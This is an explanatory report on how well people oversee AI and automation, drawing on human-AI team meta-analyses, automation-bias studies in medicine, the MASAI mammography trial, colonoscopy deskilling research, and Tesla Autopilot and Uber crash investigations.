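In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, physicians with AI did worse than the AI alone, which fits a broader pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

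| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all experiments | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone, where people did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two alone, where the AI did better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but the two together did better than either alone mainly when people were better than the AI at the task. In one series of experiments, people identified birds in pictures with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. When the same researchers asked people to detect fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent.

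In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who can barely recognise a fake review, for example, cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. When people chose between fixed options, as in most diagnosis, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They seemed to do better than either alone when people created something, although those gains could have been due to chance.

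Nearly all of these experiments predate today's language models, but studies of newer systems have mostly confirmed the result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few researchers had measured the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

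Medical studies have found the same gap, sometimes a very large one. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. *RareLens* (2026) tested a more specialised system on the whole process of caring for patients with rare diseases. The system alone succeeded in 21.3 per cent of cases, more than twice the 10.0 per cent for physicians who used it. Unaided physicians succeeded in 0.8 per cent.

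Other recent results are more encouraging, although they compare assisted doctors only with unaided ones, which is the easier standard. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, live AI help raised diagnostic accuracy from 62 to 75 per cent. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, senior orthopaedic doctors' accuracy rose from 59 to 83 per cent after they read Claude Sonnet 4.5's suggestions, though some of the gain may have come from seeing the same 40 cases a second time.

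The most serious challenge to the meta-analysis concerns how researchers run these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When participants had both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the human-AI team tended to outperform the better of the two working alone (*g* = 0.30). When they had explanations but no feedback, the team did clearly worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31). None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the difference could have other causes, but it fits the heart-sound results, where nobody could learn whose judgement to trust.

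It is less certain that feedback would help on a ward, because a radiologist may not learn a biopsy result until weeks later, and a nurse may never find out what happened to a patient who moved to another unit. Dividing the work may be more practical. In the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is also only an association.

### Objections to the experiments

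Morey and his colleagues mostly tested students, which is a fair criticism of the study. Rayo replies that a sample of 462 from a target population for such tools gives the team high confidence, since its usual studies have 20 to 30 participants. But adding more students doesn't make the sample more like experienced nurses, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether the results apply to them. The researchers did adjust for clinical experience, and they argue in AI Frontiers that years of experience do not reliably predict who recovers from an AI's mistakes.

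Studies of qualified doctors give that argument some support. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes an experiment in Lahore with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that taught them to evaluate AI answers. Half could consult accurate suggestions for all six cases and scored 84.9 per cent. The rest, whose suggestions contained planted errors in three cases, scored 73.3 per cent. In a larger American experiment, systematically biased predictions lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Experience did not affect the heart-sound results, and among radiologists reading mammograms it reduced but did not remove the effect of wrong advice, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*.

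Historical cases and recordings leave out much of the information clinicians use. A nurse at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and sweating whatever the red bar shows, and a doctor who doubts a heart sound can examine the patient again. This limitation matters more for bedside care than for remote monitoring, where the nurse sees little more than a screen. Participants also knew that no real patient would suffer from a mistake, but they had none of the fatigue, interruptions and time pressure of a ward, which Schlicker and colleagues think would make oversight harder.

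The heart-sound AI also failed unusually fast, with its accuracy falling from 90 per cent to zero within 40 recordings. A real system might fail more gradually or fluctuate, and the experiment cannot show whether doctors would find that easier or harder to notice. Because the blocks always came in the same order, tiredness could have contributed to the decline, although the stable accuracy of the physicians' first answers makes this unlikely. The last block combined wrong answers with mismatched traces, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

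Neither experiment can show how often such harm would occur, because no hospital would knowingly keep an AI that is always wrong, and Morey and his colleagues deliberately included cases that their algorithm got badly wrong. Morey argues that an algorithm "can never be perfect", so people who work with it must be able to cope when it performs poorly. This is a good reason to test bad cases, as long as nobody takes the results as an estimate of everyday performance. To estimate the overall risk, a hospital would have to combine the harm per wrong answer with how often the AI is wrong about its own patients.

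A better AI makes fewer errors, but people may be less prepared for the ones it does make. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI checked résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Laboratory participants who see many errors in an hour may be more suspicious of the AI than a doctor whose system has been right all month.

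Software can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 per cent of the time unaided and 50 per cent when shown inaccurate predictions. When the software withheld those predictions, accuracy rose to 55 per cent. But more patients who needed treatment then went untreated, perhaps because some clinicians took the lack of a prediction as reassurance.

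### Whether to overrule a more accurate AI

If an AI is more accurate than the doctor who checks it, the doctor's corrections may do more harm than good. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, physicians would have scored 90 per cent instead of 81 if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* warns against double standards for software that works better and more safely than people. On this view, a hospital that would not let a less accurate test overrule a more accurate one should not let a less accurate doctor overrule a more accurate AI.

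Vaccaro and colleagues give the main counterargument, that even where an AI is more accurate on average, it may be worth keeping people in the process if they reduce the number of rare but very serious errors. Average accuracy also doesn't show differences between patients. The nurses in Ohio easily assessed some patients whom the algorithm got wrong, and they were more accurate than the algorithm on those patients.

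How often the person must be right depends on which mistake is worse. In a decision with two options, every overruling either corrects an error or creates one. If both errors are equally bad, overruling helps only when the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases in which people overrule it. If missing an emergency costs *M* and an unnecessary check costs *C*, overruling an all-clear is worthwhile when the AI is wrong in a share of those cases greater than

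*C* / (*M* + *C*).

If a missed emergency is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary check, a nurse who is worried about a patient the AI rates as safe should act when there is more than a 5 per cent chance that she is right. She should dismiss an AI warning only if she is more than 95 per cent sure that it is false. A hospital could therefore let any nurse call for help against the AI's advice but require a second opinion before anyone dismisses a serious warning. Extra calls take up staff time, so this policy works only if *C* includes the patients who wait longer because of them.

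Removing the power to overrule an AI would be riskier than it looks, because an AI that is more accurate than staff at first may not stay that way. The heart-sound system outperformed the physicians at first but was no better than a coin toss by the third block. If the physicians had been unable to overrule it, their accuracy in the last block would have been zero. Most of them did not notice the decline, so a hospital cannot rely on individual doctors to report it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers monitor systems across many patients. Hospitals could also record each overruling and what happened to the patient, to show whether staff corrections help.

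Doctors may also have legal reasons not to overrule an AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research that found doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who accepts the AI's answers to protect herself will miss whatever the AI misses, even if her own first judgement was correct.

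## Breast and bowel cancer screening with AI

In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a large Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, even though they overruled the AI's most serious warnings more often than they followed them. The trial shows that people and an AI can divide safety-critical work successfully. A Polish study of bowel examinations points to a possible drawback of such help, because doctors who had become used to AI found fewer growths when they worked without it.

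### How MASAI divided the reading

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). Many countries are short of radiologists, who spend most of their reading time on healthy women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MASAI trial used software called Transpara to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which its makers had calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score.

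| Risk score | Radiologists | What the AI showed them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10H (roughly the top 1 per cent) | Two | The same, with a warning label |

Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they turned them on. They were instructed to do this at the end of the reading, and to recall every woman with a 10H score for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

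The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They called this a "beneficial bias" and expected it to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less likely to recall healthy women with low scores.

An invented example shows why second readings should be allocated by score. Suppose 10,000 women have 50 detectable cancers, and 44 of these are among the 700 women with a score of 10. The first radiologist misses 20 per cent of cancers, and a second would catch half of the missed ones. Second readings of the 700 high-scoring mammograms would find 4.4 cancers, or about one for every 160 readings. Second readings of the other 9,300 would find 0.6 cancers, or one for every 15,500 readings.

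The weakness of this method is that a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who has already seen that score. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, tested Transpara on old mammograms, using the same version as MASAI. That version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0 per cent of those that appeared between screenings. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5 per cent and left the second almost unchanged. Updating the software therefore changes which women get a second reader, so a screening programme should recheck its thresholds after each update.

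### What MASAI found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The women did not know which group they were in. Sixteen radiologists read the images, and each rolled a die before every session to decide which group's images to read.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include cancers that the radiologists overlooked and cancers that grew quickly after the screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number in each group.

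| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found 29 per cent more cancers than standard double reading, with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. A programme that gives only a share *h* of mammograms a second reading saves (1 − *h*)/2 of the readings. In MASAI *h* was 7.2 per cent, which would save 46 per cent. The actual saving was slightly smaller, probably because of the joint meetings and the mammograms that the software failed to score.

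The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported screening did not increase the rate by more than 20 per cent, and the plausible range for the change was from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. This is good evidence that halving the reading did not cause serious harm, but it does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The AI-supported group also had more cancers in total, 420 against 355. Randomisation should have made the groups similar, so most of the extra 65 were presumably cancers that would otherwise have appeared more than two years later, or never. Finding these cancers early helps patients whose cancer is dangerous but harms those treated for one that would never have caused symptoms. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and there was no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind that most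 often leads to unnecessary treatment. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, MASAI did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

Radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of the women with a 10H score, although their instructions favoured recall. Recalling all 655 would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 they made. The low number of false alarms therefore depended on radiologists being able and willing to reject the AI's warnings.

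The radiologists were unusually well placed to do this because eleven of the sixteen read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and they learned what further tests had shown in the women they recalled. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback may explain why detection increased more in the whole trial than in an early analysis of 80,000 women, where it rose by 20 per cent. The trial also covered only one country, one AI system and one make of X-ray machine. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening, and their results should show how well the method works with other staff and equipment.

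### Wrong suggestions in the laboratory

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that wrong AI suggestions can badly mislead radiologists. In the study, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast findings. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI, though the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

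| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience helped, but even these radiologists misclassified more than half of the images for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The table has no results for unaided reading, so it does not show how many of those images they would have classified correctly on their own.

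In screening, AI may also do harm by failing to mark a cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it.

### Why both results can be true

The AI in the laboratory was wrong far more often than a working system should be. If radiologists classify a share *A* of images correctly when the suggestion is right and *B* when it is wrong, and a share *e* of suggestions are wrong, their overall accuracy is

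(1 − *e*)*A* + *eB*.

For the very experienced radiologists, this gives 71 per cent when 30 per cent of suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment, and 82 per cent when only 2 per cent are wrong. The calculation assumes that they respond to a wrong suggestion in the same way however rare wrong suggestions are. That is doubtful, because the recruiters with the better AI checked less carefully.

The mix of cases matters too. Suppose the AI marks 90 of 100 cancers. With its help, radiologists find 90 per cent of those instead of 75 per cent, but their detection of the other ten falls from 71 to 39 per cent, as in the eye-tracking study. They find 85 cancers instead of 75, but only four of the ten that the AI missed, instead of seven. A trial like MASAI would record this as a success, and for most women it would be, but some would have been safer without the AI. Women with invasive lobular cancer,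 which can be hard to see on a mammogram, may be one such group. In MASAI, radiologists found 31 of these cancers with AI and 40 without it, though the difference may be due to chance.

The AI also had a different role in the two studies. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists a finished answer on a scale whose neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart. MASAI's software marked a place on the image, which a radiologist could quickly inspect, and a second radiologist read the cases with the highest scores. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that advice is safer when people can check it easily. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving the same radiologists both kinds of advice.

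The order of reading is a weaker explanation. MASAI's radiologists looked at the image before they saw the marks, but they already knew the risk score, and judging first did not protect doctors in the heart-sound experiment. The ScreenTrustCAD study kept radiologists and AI more separate. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could then send a case that neither had selected to a joint discussion. This keeps their errors more independent of the AI's, but it does not reduce the number of first readings.

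### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI can draw a box around a suspected growth on the live video. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, it raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

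Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how doctors who had used AI assistance performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the date determined whether doctors used it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

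The unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The rates in this table for the period after the AI's introduction were calculated from each centre's published totals.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, unassisted | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
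| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

In the same months, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI. Comparing only those months would suggest that AI raised the detection rate by about three percentage points, but the rate with AI was still below the 28.4 per cent that the doctors had achieved before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the unassisted group were already used to working with it.

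### Was it deskilling?

The study had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The researchers could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 37 per cent of patients, and they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

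Rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, in which a more ordinary period tends to follow an unusually good one. That could explain why the rate fell further at centre 3 than at centre 2, but it could explain the fall across all four centres only if the first three months were unusually good overall.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, AI is unlikely to have eroded decades of skill in that time. A drop in effort or attention on days without AI is more plausible, and the researchers suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused. If so, the problem might be quicker to reverse than a true loss of skill, though it would be just as bad for the patients examined without AI.

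The harm to patients is also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, and doctors found six cancers before the AI was introduced and eight afterward. The growths they missed were therefore probably less advanced, and most such growths never become cancer.

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) described its finding as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably handles part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can pay more attention to other parts, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel wall. The study did not measure whether doctors improved at anything else. Its researchers replied to the letters by calling their work hypothesis-generating and asking for rigorous trials.

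### Later studies

Two other studies found no such decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies performed over three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent improved even in the rooms without AI, and the others neither improved nor declined there. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that it came from a single centre and that some of the researchers had developed the AI.

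In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues studied 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
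| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but they did no better afterwards than before once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower after AI than before, with a plausible range from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. The Polish estimate, 31 per cent lower, is outside that range. But the two studies used different measures, and the Norwegian one leaves out the smallest growths.

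Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, so the disagreement is not simply between rival research groups. Together, the three studies make a rapid, general loss of skill among experienced endoscopists unlikely. They do not rule out a smaller decline, or one that depends on how a hospital uses the AI.

### Unassisted practice and monitoring

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. The idea resembles the manual shifts that Bainbridge proposed for plant operators, and it is easy to try. But the Polish doctors already had days without AI, and their detection rate fell on those days. The Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and their detection rate did not fall. MASAI's radiologists regularly read without AI because the trial randomly assigned which screenings used it, but nobody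 tested whether this preserved their skill. Unassisted practice may need to include something more, such as feedback on what the doctor missed, to preserve skill.

The same letter recommends that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI. Okumura and colleagues used a cumulative sum, a running total that makes a gradual change visible. For a doctor who normally finds adenomas in 28 per cent of examinations, the total rises by 0.28 after each examination in which she finds none and falls by 0.72 after each one in which she finds any. It stays near zero while she performs as usual. If her rate drops to 22 per cent, the total rises by an average of 0.06 per examination.

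After 200 examinations, the total would have reached about 12, roughly twice the typical random variation of 6. After 34 examinations, the average number of unassisted examinations per doctor in the later Polish period, it would be about 2, less than the random variation. A hospital would therefore need hundreds of unassisted examinations to detect this decline in one doctor, though it could detect one across a whole department sooner.

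Monitoring is even harder in breast screening. If screening detects five cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees only about 25 cancers. Programmes could instead test radiologists on old images with known outcomes, although people may concentrate harder in a test than at work. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes audits of unaided skill as a proposal that still needs testing.

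Other suggested remedies aim to keep doctors thinking while they use the AI. Dratsch told RSNA that systems could show a confidence level for each answer and that hospitals could teach staff how the AI reaches its answers. He also said that staff who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias. His experiment tested none of these ideas. Budzyń and colleagues mention cognitive forcing, which did not help in the heart-sound experiment.

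### When lost skill matters

If AI is nearly always available and improves results, a hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill. Suppose AI raises a doctor's detection rate by *g* points when it is on, while reliance on it lowers her rate by *d* points when it is off. Her overall rate improves if the AI is on for a share of examinations greater than

*d* / (*g* + *d*).

AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a 4-point gain in adenoma detection at American veterans' hospitals that adopted AI, in a randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Given this gain and the 6-point loss in Poland, AI would have to be available more than 60 per cent of the time to improve detection overall. On the Polish figures alone, even constant availability would not be enough, because doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had before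 its introduction.

A higher detection rate may not lead to fewer cancers. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that many of the extra adenomas AI helps to find are tiny, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer. In a conference study reported by HMP Global Learning Network, however, 0.11 per cent of patients in the AI era developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy, compared with 0.21 per cent before AI was introduced. Other aspects of care may also have improved between the two periods.

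Doctors using AI still need the skill to find what it misses and to reject its false alarms, as MASAI's radiologists did for most of the women with a 10H score. The software can also fail to give a score, as it did for 368 examinations in MASAI, or about one in 144. The plan for these was ordinary double reading, which works only while the programme has enough radiologists who can read without AI. A programme that has halved its reading may eventually employ fewer of them.

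The greatest uncertainty is about doctors who learn their job with AI, the generation Bainbridge worried about. Even the inexperienced doctors in Norway had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, and Okumura and colleagues excluded examinations by novices. None of these studies followed doctors who had AI from their first examination.

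## Drivers who must supervise a car that drives itself

Partial driving automation steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over when the car makes a mistake. Engineers class it as Level 2 on a scale from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Unlike a driverless taxi, a Level 2 car needs a driver, who remains responsible for everything it does. A radiologist who doubts an AI's mark on a mammogram can look at the image again, but a driver whose car is heading for a stopped lorry has only a few seconds to act. Bainbridge's plant operators had a similar job, but they were trained for it, and most car owners have had no such training.

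Tesla sells two such systems. Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets.

### Intended use and how the car enforces it

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, describes what Tesla told buyers of a 2019 Model S. According to the manual, Autosteer was only for highways and other limited-access roads, and the driver had to be fully attentive and hold the wheel. Drivers had to enable it on the touchscreen while parked, and each time they switched it on, they got a message to keep their hands on the wheel. But the software let them use it on ordinary two-lane roads, where it merely capped the speed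 at 45 miles an hour.

Tesla's website uses the slogan "Drives for You" for FSD, and a footnote in smaller print adds that the driver must actively supervise and that the car is not autonomous. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), includes both.

The car checks the driver's attention with a sensor that detects small turning forces on the steering wheel. Newer cars also have a camera that monitors the driver. If she doesn't respond to a visual reminder, the car sounds a warning, and if she ignores that too, she gets a "strikeout" and loses Autopilot for the rest of the drive. NHTSA mentioned the strikeouts when it closed its first Autopilot investigation in 2017 without finding a pattern of defects. A driver could get around the lockout by pulling over and shifting into Park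 and then back into Drive, which counted as ending the drive.

### Attention after weeks of use

Drivers tend to become less attentive as they get used to partial automation. For *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers. After a month, drivers whose cars had a lane-centring system were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

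In a 2024 IIHS study led by Alexandra Mueller, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. The car issued 3,858 attention reminders, roughly one every three miles. About half came when the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor. Drivers learned to respond quickly, so fewer reminders escalated. Mueller concluded that escalating reminders change behaviour but may not make drivers more attentive.

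A camera that tracks the driver's eyes checks attention better than a wheel sensor, because a driver can nudge the wheel while reading a message. But watching the road may not be enough. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for 30 minutes, after which the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Still, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking straight at it. The researchers' explanation was that drivers must also understand that they need to act, and neither a camera nor a wheel sensor can measure that understanding.

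### The death in Tempe

Training and pay do not solve the problem by themselves. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a driverless car and, in the meantime, paid trained operators to sit behind the wheel and intervene.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her earlier movement with each change, so it could not predict her path. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it calculated that a collision was imminent, but it waited one second before reacting. Uber had built in this delay to prevent sudden braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.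 It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving.

The operator had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip, and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had recently cut the crew from two operators to one. It recorded the operators on camera, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage.

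Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. An employer can put a second person in the car, limit shift length and review recordings. But a private owner has no supervisor, so her attention depends on her own discipline and on the car's monitoring of her.

### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) closed an investigation that covered 2,031,220 cars. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and excluded 489 because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups.

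| Type of crash | Number | Part played by Autopilot and the driver |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | An attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 | The driver was using Autopilot in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations |
| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer | 111 | Cruise control stayed on, so the car kept going without steering assistance |

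NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 of the frontal crashes in which investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes and at least ten seconds in 19. In a related set of 135 crashes, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or braked only in the last second.

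A simple calculation shows what five seconds allow. If a car is travelling at speed *v* towards a stationary object, and its brakes slow it at a rate *b*, a driver who takes *r* seconds to react can stop in time if the object is at least

*r* + *v*/(2*b*)

seconds away at the original speed. At 65 miles an hour (29 metres per second), with firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, the second term is 2.1 seconds. With five seconds' warning, the driver therefore has 2.9 seconds to react. That is ample for someone who is watching the road and expects to brake. Someone who has to look up from a phone, see the obstacle and realise that the car is not braking could easily use up all of it.

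NHTSA noted that these drivers had crashed even though they met Tesla's requirements for attention. The monitoring could therefore work as designed and still not keep the driver engaged. The regulator concluded that the monitoring was too weak for a system that could do so much, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what Autopilot could do. In its view, the gap led to foreseeable misuse, which appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

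NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and called Tesla an outlier. In the other cars it tested, lane-centring resumed by itself after the driver made a small steering correction. In a Tesla, the wheel resisted the correction, and enough force switched Autosteer off. This discourages drivers from helping to steer, which is one of the few things that might keep them attentive. It also helps explain the 111 crashes after accidental switch-offs. Of 55 such crashes studied closely, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver's steering had overridden Autosteer.

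These counts do not show that drivers crash more often with Autopilot than without it. Distracted people also hit visible obstacles in ordinary cars, and NHTSA did not analyse a comparable set of those crashes. It also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly learns of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that police record. The evidence for a defect comes from how the crashes happened, which is a fair basis for judging whether the monitoring worked.

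### The recall of December 2023

Tesla agreed to a recall and carried it out by sending new software to the cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five changes.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers accidentally switch off the steering but not the cruise control | An optional setting that switches off both together |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs |
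| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring just after it starts |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the cabin camera is available |
| Drivers overlook the alerts | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in two models |

The suspension limited how often a driver could escape a lockout by shifting into Park and back, but it applied only after three or five strikeouts. The other changes were weaker. Drivers could still use Autopilot on roads that the manual excluded, and owners of existing cars had to find the new switch-off setting in a menu. NHTSA's testers found that they could turn the setting off again while driving.

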